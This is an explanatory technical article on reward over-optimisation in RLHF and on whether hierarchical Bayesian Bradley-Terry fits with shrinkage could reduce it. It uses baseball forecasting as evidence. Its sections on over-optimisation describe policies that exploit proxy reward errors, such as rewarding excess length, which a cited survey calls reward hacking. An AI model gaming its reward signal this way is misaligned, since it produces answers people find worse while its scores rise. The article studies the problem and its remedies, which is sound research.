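# Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry reward models and reward over-optimisation in RLHF

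## Preference pairs, reward models and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a second neural network, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any answer, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The usual reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that also underlies chess ratings. Developers usually fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

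If a language model is trained too far towards high reward scores, people often find its answers worse even as the scores keep rising. This well-known problem is called over-optimisation. One possible remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian fit of the Bradley-Terry model, an approach taken from sports statistics, where many teams have played few games. It treats the unknown strengths as draws from a population and pulls estimates based on little data towards the population mean, an effect known as shrinkage. Whether this would help a reward model depends on where the ordinary fit goes wrong and how those errors then affect optimisation.

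### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. In the example, a person asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The record contains only the prompt, the two responses and the choice, so it doesn't show how strong the preference was or whether accuracy, caution or length decided it.

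The Bradley-Terry model supplies a scale by assumption. It gives each response an unobserved number, its strength, which in this setting is its reward r. The probability that response A beats response B is then

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Rewards are therefore on a log-odds scale, where each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. (Elo ratings in chess use the same model on a larger scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten.) The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding five points to every response to a prompt would not change them, and developers have to fix the zero by convention. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*,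 set theirs so that the human-written summaries in their dataset scored 0 on average.

A sports league has a fixed list of teams, and each of them plays. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, and almost none of them will ever appear in a comparison. The reward therefore has to be a function of the text. Developers typically take a trained language model, remove its output layer and attach a new one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. They then adjust the whole network to minimise the average, over all recorded pairs, of

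loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that the person chose and y_l the one that lost. Minimising this loss is the same thing as maximising the likelihood. A pair costs 0.69 if the network scores both responses alike, 0.05 if the winner leads by three points, and 3.05 if the winner trails by three. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a force equal to the probability that the network currently gives to the wrong result. The force weakens as the gap widens, but it never reaches zero.

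*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that preference data often contain only one label per pair, or a few at most. If A won every recorded comparison with B, and each response had its own freely fitted score, a wider gap between the scores would always fit better, so the maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap would be infinite. Even a single comparison would make the model certain that A would be preferred to B. Real reward models do not go that far, because the network shares its parameters across all pairs and developers stop training early, often after a single pass through the data. But their scores still don't show how much evidence supports them.

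### Two ways of optimising the score

The simpler use of a reward model leaves the language model as it is. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest. The language model, seen as a distribution over responses to each prompt, is the policy, and best-of-n in effect turns the starting policy, π_ref, into a new one that favours high scores. The usual measure of how far a new policy π has moved is the KL divergence: the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree. For best-of-n the standard formula is

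KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and only about 10 for n = 60,000.

This formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows the gap with an example that has only two possible outputs, each equally likely. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula is close enough for long answers, where the same text is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples.

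Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that did well, in steps that it deliberately keeps small. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

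Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which they had trained the reward model. The coefficient β sets the price of movement. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

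π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum keeps the starting policy's preferences and multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward.

A smaller KL coefficient β amplifies errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by one point relative to another. The optimal policy's odds between the two are then wrong by a factor of 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Best-of-n is less sensitive in one respect, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. But a larger n makes it more likely that the samples include a response the reward model badly overrates.

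### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect with human judges. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries of Reddit posts with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and with the most optimisation the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

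Each point on such a curve requires a new round of human labels, which makes the shape hard to study in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the human judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as the winner, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. On the rest they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised against the score of one of these, the proxy reward. Because the gold model can score any response without new human labels, they could measure the gold reward at every stage.

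One of their examples illustrates the mechanism with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. By n = 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold score had risen back to 0.55. Gold scores are this erratic on single prompts, but their average over many prompts rises smoothly and then falls as n grows, while the average proxy score keeps rising.

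Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the hump for each method. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, is

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. Roughly, α measures how quickly the gold reward improves at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation reduces it later. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero by d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well when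 they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaked. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n are hard to compare by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it for the same change in score. Their gold rewards look much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward.

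Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several KL penalty strengths and plotted the gold reward against the divergence from the starting policy. The runs all fell on the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle earlier on that curve, much as stopping the training early would have done. The result most relevant to remedies is that it did not increase the gold reward at any given divergence. It did increase the proxy reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their training settings, so it is weak evidence that KL penalties never help. But it is consistent with the form of the penalty, which applies at the same rate to any departure from the starting policy, however little information the preference data contain about the responses the policy is moving towards.

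Later work found the same rise and fall in direct methods, which fit the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, saw it with three such methods on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. *RePO* (2025) shows a similar rise and fall in a newer direct method as its main training setting varies. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the problem as persisting across RLHF, direct methods and selection among sampled answers.

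### Sampling error as a cause

A natural first guess is that the proxy is simply the gold reward plus random noise, and that selecting for high scores selects partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues worked out what would follow. If the gold reward X and the noise Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then a response whose proxy score is c points above average has an expected gold reward above average by

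c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When noise and signal are equal, a response that looks two points better than average is expected to be only one point better. The ratio of true to apparent improvement is always positive, so a higher proxy reward still means a higher gold reward on average, and optimisation would never do harm. Noise that is the same size for every response can therefore explain why the gold reward lags behind the proxy, but not why it falls.

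For the true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must be worse on the responses that optimisation favours. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to this. In their example, if longer answers were always better within the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model can predict held-out preferences accurately and still fail on the optimised policy's responses, because those come from a different distribution.

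Some of this must be sampling error, meaning that a different or larger set of comparisons would have given a different score. Rafailov and colleagues, in their study of direct methods, give an example with three possible responses. The first two are compared twice, and each wins once. The loss then requires only that the policy treat those two alike. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them fits perfectly, and so does one that puts all its probability on the third response, which was never compared with anything. A separate reward model also has no data on the third response, although the network will still give it a score by generalising.

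The experiments support this. When Gao and colleagues kept the proxy at 12 million parameters and trained it on more comparisons, the gold reward rose and over-optimisation lessened. Training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold reward, but using four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and again found that the peak gold reward rises with the number of comparisons. In Gao's main design the labels contained no noise, so the sampling error came entirely from which pairs happened to be in the data. With human labels, randomness in the choices themselves adds further error.

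The hump also has causes other than sampling error. A small proxy may be unable to represent the gold reward however many pairs it is trained on. Gao and colleagues note that the gold design excludes another cause, which is that people may choose an answer that only looks better. More labels of the same kind would then reproduce the mistake more faithfully. Shrinkage is designed to reduce sampling error by pulling estimates towards the mean, more strongly when they are based on less data. Whether it flattens the hump therefore depends on how much of the hump comes from sampling error, and on whether the pull is strongest on the responses that the policy would otherwise exploit.

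## How a hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry fit works

When A beats B in the only comparison either of them ever enters, the maximum-likelihood gap between their strengths is infinite, as the previous section explained. A Bayesian fit adds a prior, which is a distribution over the strengths that seemed plausible before the result came in. Take a standard normal prior (mean 0, variance 1) for each strength, independently. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution of strengths that remain plausible afterwards. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

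log σ(r_A − r_B) − r_A²/2 − r_B²/2.

At the peak the derivative with respect to r_A is zero, so r_A = 1 − σ(d), where d = r_A − r_B. The derivative with respect to r_B gives r_B = −r_A. Each strength therefore lies half the gap away from zero, and

1 − σ(d) = d/2.

The left side is the effect of the comparison, which widens the gap, and the right side is the effect of the prior, which narrows it. The two sides are equal at d ≈ 0.675, which gives A a 66% chance of winning a rematch. The gap grows as A wins more comparisons, but it stays finite. If A had won five out of five, the left side would be multiplied by 5 and the gap would be 1.63, which gives an 84% chance. A hundred wins out of a hundred would give a gap of 3.91, or 98%.

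Besides its peak, the posterior for the gap has a mean of 0.73 and a variance of 1.47. The variance was 2 before the comparison, so a single result removes only about a quarter of it. A developer who optimises against the posterior mean benefits from the shrinkage but ignores the variance. Lowering a reward because its variance is large is a further decision, known as pessimism.

### When the maximum-likelihood fit exists

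Lester Ford Jr. worked out in 1957 exactly when the Bradley-Terry model has a finite and unique maximum-likelihood fit. His condition, as restated by Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, is that however the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of each comparison, it must be possible to follow the arrows from any item to any other.

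If A beat B and B beat C, Ford's condition fails because nothing beat A. If C also beat A, the condition holds and the fit is finite, with all three strengths equal. This example illustrates the point in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) that linking all the items through comparisons is not enough, and that Ford's condition can't be checked until the outcomes are known.

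Butler and Whelan explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that when the condition fails, some fitted probabilities can be 0 or 1. Others may be undetermined, such as those between members of two groups that were never compared with each other. Wu, Junker and Niezink think it more reasonable to analyse the groups separately in such cases.

That advice doesn't help with preference data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in a single pair. No comparisons then link one pair to another, and each pair has one winner and one loser, so the data are about as far from meeting Ford's condition as they can be. They contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard that had more than 1.7 million comparisons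 among 130 models, with each model appearing in over 26,000 on average. Estimating N separate strengths consistently requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

A proper prior gives a finite answer in all of these cases. Where two groups never met, the difference between their averages keeps its prior mean of zero and its prior variance. Phelan and Whelan (2017), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball*, give this protection as one reason to use the Bayesian approach, but add that it is hardly ever necessary for a baseball season.

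### The full hierarchy

The standard normal prior in the example fixed the spread of strengths at 1. If the true spread is much smaller, this prior shrinks too little, and if the true spread is larger it shrinks too much. A hierarchical model treats the spread as one more unknown. With raters who differ in how sharply they judge, the full model is:

- r_i ~ N(0, τ²) for the strength of each response i;
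- τ ~ a prior on positive numbers;
- log a_j ~ N(0, s²) for the slope of each rater j, with a prior on s as well;
- P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(a_j · (r_A − r_B)).

Carpenter (2018), in *The Bradley-Terry Model of Ranking via Paired Comparisons*, fits the model without raters. He calls his lognormal prior on the spread of abilities somewhat arbitrary, but it should matter little when there are many players. He simulated 2,500 matches among 50 players whose abilities came from a standard normal distribution. The estimated spread was 1.14, with a 90% interval from 0.95 to 1.36. With about a hundred matches per player, a Bayesian fit with the spread fixed at 1 gave nearly the same abilities as maximum likelihood, as expected with so much data.

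Phelan and Whelan instead take their prior on the spread from the previous baseball season. They want the prior on team strengths to treat all teams alike, treat winning and losing symmetrically, stay the same if a team drops out, and be a proper distribution. They know of two families that qualify, and choose the normal because it assumes the least for a given variance.

The rater slope a_j measures how strongly a rater's choices respond to differences in reward. At a slope of zero the rater picks at random, and at a very large slope the rater almost always picks the better response. Sun and colleagues calculate how often raters pick the better of two random responses to one prompt, assuming that rewards for that prompt follow a normal distribution. The rate is 67% when the slope times the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, and 78% when the product is 2.

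The probabilities depend only on the product of slope and reward difference, so doubling every slope and halving every reward would leave them unchanged. The model above fixes the scale by centring the log slopes on zero, which makes the median slope 1. It also keeps every slope positive, so it cannot represent a rater who consistently prefers the worse response.

Another way to model unreliable raters is to suppose that they sometimes guess. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026), rater j makes a normal Bradley-Terry judgement with probability q_j and otherwise chooses at random. The guessing and low-slope models differ most on easy pairs. A rater with a low slope still gets a very lopsided pair right, but one who guesses a fifth of the time is right at most 90% of the time. The guessing model therefore suits raters who are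 not paying attention, while a low slope suits those who find the distinctions hard.

### How far each estimate moves

A Stan tutorial describes three ways to estimate many similar unknowns (Stan is the statistical software Carpenter uses). Complete pooling gives them all one value, while no pooling estimates each from its own data alone. Partial pooling falls between the two, and the estimated variance of the population determines how close it is to each.

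The amount of pooling has a simple formula when everything is normal. Let θ_j be some trait of rater j, such as the slope, and suppose that it varies across the population with mean μ and variance τ² (here the variance of the trait, not of the strengths). The rater's own data give an estimate e_j, which differs from θ_j by sampling error with variance V_j. The logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

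−(e_j − θ_j)²/(2V_j) − (θ_j − μ)²/(2τ²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (e_j − θ_j)/V_j = (θ_j − μ)/τ², and solving for θ_j gives

θ_j = w_j·e_j + (1 − w_j)·μ, where w_j = τ²/(τ² + V_j).

The weight w_j is the share of the fitted slope that comes from rater j's own estimate, and the rest comes from the population mean. If τ² = 1, w_j is 0.2 for a rater with few comparisons and V_j = 4, and 0.8 for a rater with V_j = 0.25. If both have an estimated slope of 3 and the population mean is 1, the fit assigns them slopes of 1.4 and 2.6. The posterior variance is w_j·V_j, which is 0.8 for the first rater and 0.2 for the second.

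The sampling variance V depends on both the number of comparisons and how informative each one is. For a strength, an even contest against an opponent of known strength provides 1/4 unit of information, so V is about 4/n after n contests, or 4 after one contest and 0.25 after sixteen. For a rater's slope, the information also grows with the square of the reward difference, so even a large number of closely matched pairs provides very little information about the slope.

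In practice, τ² also has to be estimated from the data. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses the method of moments, subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the separate estimates across raters. If the estimates have a variance of 1.5 and the average sampling variance is 0.5, then the estimate of τ² is 1. A negative result counts as zero, and every rater then receives the population mean. This empirical Bayes method uses a single value of τ², while a full hierarchical fit averages over the plausible values. The difference matters most when there are few raters. Raj argues that a small error in τ² has only a second-order effect on accuracy, because the risk is flat around the true value.

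The formula is only approximate for the Bradley-Terry model, because a choice between two responses is not a normally distributed measurement. It does not apply to A and B in the opening example, because they have no finite estimates to shrink, although the posterior still exists. The same kind of weighting appears in other models. Aczel and colleagues put a Beta prior on each rater's q_j, and in their update the prior works like a set of imaginary comparisons. With prior settings of 9 and 3, for example, it counts as ten comparisons, of which eight were real judgements. A rater with ten comparisons of their own then gets an estimate halfway between their own record and 0.8, and after a thousand comparisons the prior hardly matters.

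### Baselines cancel

Many people who rate things have a personal baseline. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give a mediocre answer 70 and another give it 40. Suppose rater j's private score for a response is a_j·r + b_j, where b_j is the rater offset. When the rater compares two responses, the difference is

(a_j·r_A + b_j) − (a_j·r_B + b_j) = a_j·(r_A − r_B),

and the offset has disappeared. Pairwise choices contain no information about it, so a hierarchical model that included offsets would simply return their prior. Raj can estimate offsets only because he works with scores from 0 to 100 instead of pairs.

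If every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt x, a constant added to the reward of every response to x cancels in the same way. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls this constant C(x). Because it cancels, pooling across raters or prompts can affect scale, meaning how sharply a rater discriminates or how widely the responses to a prompt differ in quality, but it cannot correct baselines.

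A prompt's offset would no longer cancel if raters compared responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons, which would link the levels of different prompts. A rater's offset would still cancel. A bias towards whichever response appears first would not cancel, but one can model it with an intercept, as Carpenter suggests for the advantage of playing white in chess. A rater's taste for some feature of the responses, such as length, would not cancel either, because the feature differs between the two.

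The missing baseline creates a practical problem when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that if each model settles on its own C(x), the median or minimum of their scores means nothing. They add a small penalty on (r_A + r_B)², which draws the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. This is half of what a normal prior does, since

r_A² + r_B² = ½(r_A + r_B)² + ½(r_A − r_B)².

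Their penalty keeps the term that fixes the level and leaves out the term that shrinks the gap.

A score's variance also depends on where the zero of the scale is set. If one response is the reference, with its score fixed at zero, its variance is zero by definition, and a badly chosen reference makes every other score look more uncertain. Wu, Junker and Niezink prove that making the scores sum to zero gives the smallest total variance, and in their examples this concentrates the uncertainty on the items with few comparisons. The variance of the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt doesn't depend on where the zero is set, so it is safer to use in a penalty.

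### From separate items to a network

If each response appeared in a single pair and had its own independent strength, the hierarchical model could not learn the spread τ. Before the result, A and B are interchangeable, so each has an even chance of winning whatever τ is. The data are therefore equally probable under every τ, so the posterior for τ is the same as the prior. Repeated judgements of a pair would help, because two independent judgements agree half the time if all responses are equally good (τ = 0), 64% of the time if τ = 1, and nearly always if τ is very large. But preference data often have only one label per pair, as noted in the previous section.

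Reward models avoid this problem by sharing information between responses. In the simplest version, the network turns each prompt x and response y into numerical features φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model then becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Statisticians have used versions of this model since the 1970s.

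The prior now applies to the weights, for instance an independent w ~ N(0, γ²) for each one. Under this prior, responses with similar features have similar rewards. The pooling formula still roughly describes the result for each feature. If the data alone give an estimate of a weight with sampling variance V, the fit keeps a share γ²/(γ² + V) of that estimate. V is larger for rare features, so their weights shrink heavily toward zero, while the weights on common features hardly change.

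Shrinking the weights does not necessarily shrink the rewards of unfamiliar responses. In the earlier example of a proxy that over-rewards length, suppose that longer answers won in thousands of pairs. The weight on length is then well determined and barely shrinks, so a response ten times as long as the longest in the data still receives ten times the length bonus. Length's contribution to the posterior variance grows with the square of the length, so it is a hundred times larger for that response. The posterior variance can therefore show that a response is unfamiliar when the posterior mean does not.

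The network also changes the starting point for raters. Raj observes that the standard objective drops the label identifying the rater. In effect, every rater has a slope of 1, which is complete pooling. A hierarchical model of raters would loosen the standard fit by letting raters differ, whereas a tighter prior on the weights would constrain it. Both are called partial pooling, although the first starts from complete pooling and the second from no pooling.

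### The usual baseline is already partly shrunken

Many developers add weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² on the size of the weights, to the Bradley-Terry loss. *Laplace Redux* (2021) explains that this penalty corresponds to the negative logarithm of a normal prior centred on zero, so the trained network sits at the peak of the resulting posterior. With λ = 1 on the two strengths in the opening example, weight decay gives exactly the gap of 0.675. The prior is fixed because λ is a setting rather than an unknown in the model, although choosing λ by its performance on held-out pairs is a rough way of estimating the prior's spread.

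Stopping training early has a similar effect. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) covers the case with more weights than data points and noisy labels. If training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit and the predicted probabilities stay badly wrong however large the sample. If training stops at the best time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. The best stopping time depends on the true weights, so a developer has to approximate it.

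They also compare stopping after t steps of size η with a penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth, convex loss, the early-stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised ones, and the angle between the two is at most 45 degrees. The single comparison between A and B shows the resemblance. If training starts from equal strengths and takes very small steps, the gap d after total training time T = ηt satisfies

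d + exp(d) = 1 + 2T.

Stopping at T = 1, which matches the standard normal prior, gives a gap of 0.79, compared with 0.675 under the prior. Stopping at T = 100 gives 5.3, compared with 3.9 under the matching penalty. Early stopping shrinks the gap less in both cases, but both methods keep it finite.

The resemblance between early stopping and weight decay has limits. Two solutions 45 degrees apart can rank responses quite differently, and Wu, Bartlett and colleagues construct a dataset of two points on which the distance between the solutions grows without bound as training continues. Their theorem covers training a final layer on fixed features, but not training a whole network, whose loss is not convex. The implied priors also have different centres. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while early stopping keeps them near their starting values, which for most of a reward model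 are those of the pretrained language model.

In experiments that compare a "Bayesian" reward model with a "maximum-likelihood" one, the maximum-likelihood model usually already has some shrinkage, though nobody estimated its strength from the population. The Bayesian version sometimes adds no further shrinkage. For example, the method in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) centres its distribution on the ordinary fine-tuned model's score, so it adds only the variance.

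### Approximating the posterior

The exact posterior can't be computed for a model as large as a reward model, so developers have to approximate it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long series of samples from the posterior and averages over them. It accounts for uncertainty in τ as well as in the other parameters, and Carpenter's fit for 50 players needed only 4,000 draws. But it works poorly with large numbers of parameters, and according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), most applications to neural networks train the network in the ordinary way and sample only the final layer. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss there. Developers can add it after training, even to a network that someone else trained. The full matrix of curvatures is usually too large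 to compute, so they tend to restrict it to the final layer or to a small set of added weights (an adapter), as *RewardUQ* (2026) reports. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and trains its parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. It scales well, but its accuracy is limited by the chosen family, and simple families often understate the variance. Empirical Bayes needs the least computation where a formula such as Raj's applies. It gives the shrunken estimates directly but leaves out the uncertainty about the population's spread.

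Ensembles are the most common way to estimate uncertainty in reward models, according to *RewardUQ*. Developers train several models with different random seeds, then use the average score as the estimate and the variance between the models as the uncertainty. This method has no explicit prior, and the variance measures how much the training process varies, which may not match how uncertain the reward is given the data. If the members were all final layers on the same fixed features, trained to the optimum of the same penalised loss on the same pairs, they would agree exactly, even with only a handful of comparisons. Real ensembles do disagree, but how much depends on what the members share. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore distinguish ensembles whose members share a pretrained network from those whose members were pretrained separately, which are more diverse but much more expensive.

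## Evidence from sports results

These approximations are unnecessary for a sports league, because there are only a few dozen team strengths to estimate and MCMC can sample their full posterior. Researchers can also check the forecasts against later games. Phelan and Whelan did this for Major League Baseball, where 30 teams play 162 games each.

### Forecasting a baseball season

In their model, team strengths follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Their prior on σ is a Gamma distribution centred on the spread of the previous season's maximum-likelihood strengths, with a standard deviation about 13% of that spread. The estimated spread ranged from 0.235 in 2014 to 0.316 in 2012. For the 2017 season the prior was centred on 0.262. At that value, a team one standard deviation above average beats an average team 56.5% of the time. The printed formula for the Gamma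 distribution would give a mean of 0.07, but the reported strengths fit the mean that the text describes. They fitted the model in Stan.

Only the league's spread carries over from one year to the next. Every team starts again at zero, even if it won the last championship. This follows from the four criteria for a prior described in the previous section, which Whelan set out in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (2017) to make ratings fair to the teams. Several standard priors fail these criteria. A flat prior is not a proper distribution, a Dirichlet prior on the strengths treats winning and losing differently, and the Jeffreys prior changes when a team drops out. Under the Jeffreys prior, two teams have a 25% chance of splitting a pair of games, but only a 22% chance if the league has a third team, even one that plays neither of them. A normal prior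 meets the criteria, and so does a logistic-type prior, which works like adding a few imaginary games against an average opponent, half won and half lost.

To test the forecasts, Phelan and Whelan cut a season at some date, fitted both models to the games before it, and predicted how many of its remaining games each team would win. The error is the gap between predicted and actual wins, averaged over the 30 teams. For 2017 it was:

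| Season split on | Hierarchical fit | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 8.82 | 24.65 |
| 1 May | 7.31 | 12.49 |
| 1 June | 4.72 | 6.90 |
| 15 June | 4.32 | 4.81 |
| 15 July | 3.90 | 4.01 |
| 15 August | 3.32 | 3.26 |
| 15 September | 1.75 | 1.83 |

Averages over the seasons from 2011 to 2017 show the same pattern, with a large early advantage that fades around July.

In mid-April, the hierarchical fit did only about as well as assuming that all teams were equal, which requires no data. Based on the final 2017 standings, predicting 81 wins for every team would have missed by 9.5 games on average over the full season, and so by roughly 9 over the 150 or so games left in mid-April. The hierarchical fit beat maximum likelihood at that stage because it gave much less weight to the dozen games each team had played.

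The posterior for σ in 2017 also looked much like its prior. The experiment therefore shows the value of shrinkage when earlier seasons are used to set a suitable amount. It provides much less evidence about learning that amount from the 2017 data.

### Why the advantage fades

The pooling weight from the previous section explains most of the pattern. For a team that has played n evenly matched games, it is about

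w = n / (n + 4/σ²).

With σ = 0.262, the prior carries the same weight as about 58 games (4/σ²). After 12 games, the weight on a team's own record is 0.17. It rises to about 0.53 in mid-June, 0.67 in mid-August and 0.74 at the end of the season.

By this calculation, the fit still shrinks strengths by a third in August, but its forecasts are no better than maximum likelihood's because errors in strength matter less by then. In mid-April, the typical error in a maximum-likelihood estimate of strength is about 0.58. Near even odds, each point of strength changes the chance of winning by about 25 percentage points, so that error amounts to about 22 wins over 150 games. Shrinkage cuts it to 9. In mid-August, the typical error is 0.18 with only 44 games left, or 2.0 wins, and shrinkage cuts it to 1.7. Luck over those 44 games amounts to about 3.3 wins either way, which no estimate of strength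 can remove, so the expected advantage of shrinkage is only about a tenth of a game.

Shrinkage is still useful with a full season of data. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, fitted all 2,430 games of the 2025 baseball season and chose the amount of shrinkage by testing predictions on held-out games. In one version he gave every team extra results against an imaginary average opponent, and the best setting was 40 wins and 40 losses. That total of 80 games is not far from the 58 implied by the 2017 prior. This setting reduced the estimated chance of Milwaukee, the strongest team, beating Colorado, the weakest, from 80% to 71%. Milwaukee still ranked first under every method he tried.

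### The order of the teams

In the 2017 fits, the top of the table did change with the estimate used. Maximum likelihood put Cleveland first at 0.52, followed by Houston at 0.51 and Los Angeles at 0.50. The most probable strengths under Phelan and Whelan's model are about a tenth smaller than these for the leading teams and keep almost exactly the same order. But the posterior means, which they use for their final ranking, put Los Angeles first at 0.38, with Cleveland and Houston at 0.35.

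After 162 games the posterior should be close to a normal distribution, so its peak and mean should be nearly equal. The posterior means of the top three teams are 67% to 76% of their maximum-likelihood strengths, in line with the weight of 0.74 above. The most probable strengths are 90% of the maximum-likelihood strengths and look too large. Whelan and Wodon (2020), in *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model*, later warned that the iterative method suggested for computing the most probable strengths does not work in general. An error in these figures would matter little, because Phelan and Whelan used them only to justify a shortcut in building the prior.

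The change of order has a simple explanation. At the peak of the posterior for a given σ, each team's strength satisfies

λ_i / σ² = (actual wins) − (wins expected from the fitted strengths).

If σ is very small, all the fitted strengths are close to zero and the model predicts that every team will win about half its games. The strengths are then proportional to wins above half, and the strength of the opposition no longer affects them. Los Angeles won 104 games and Cleveland 102, so Cleveland's lead under maximum likelihood must have come from credit for a harder schedule. Shrinkage reduces that credit because it also reduces the opponents' estimated strengths. Washington, with 97 wins, likewise rose from sixth to fourth, passing Boston with 93 and the New York Yankees with 91.

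These differences are small. A gap of 0.03 gives Los Angeles a 50.7% chance of beating Cleveland, and each strength has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.13. But best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so reducing every score by the same proportion would not change which response is selected. In baseball, the order changed because the teams had faced different opponents.

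### Football and hockey

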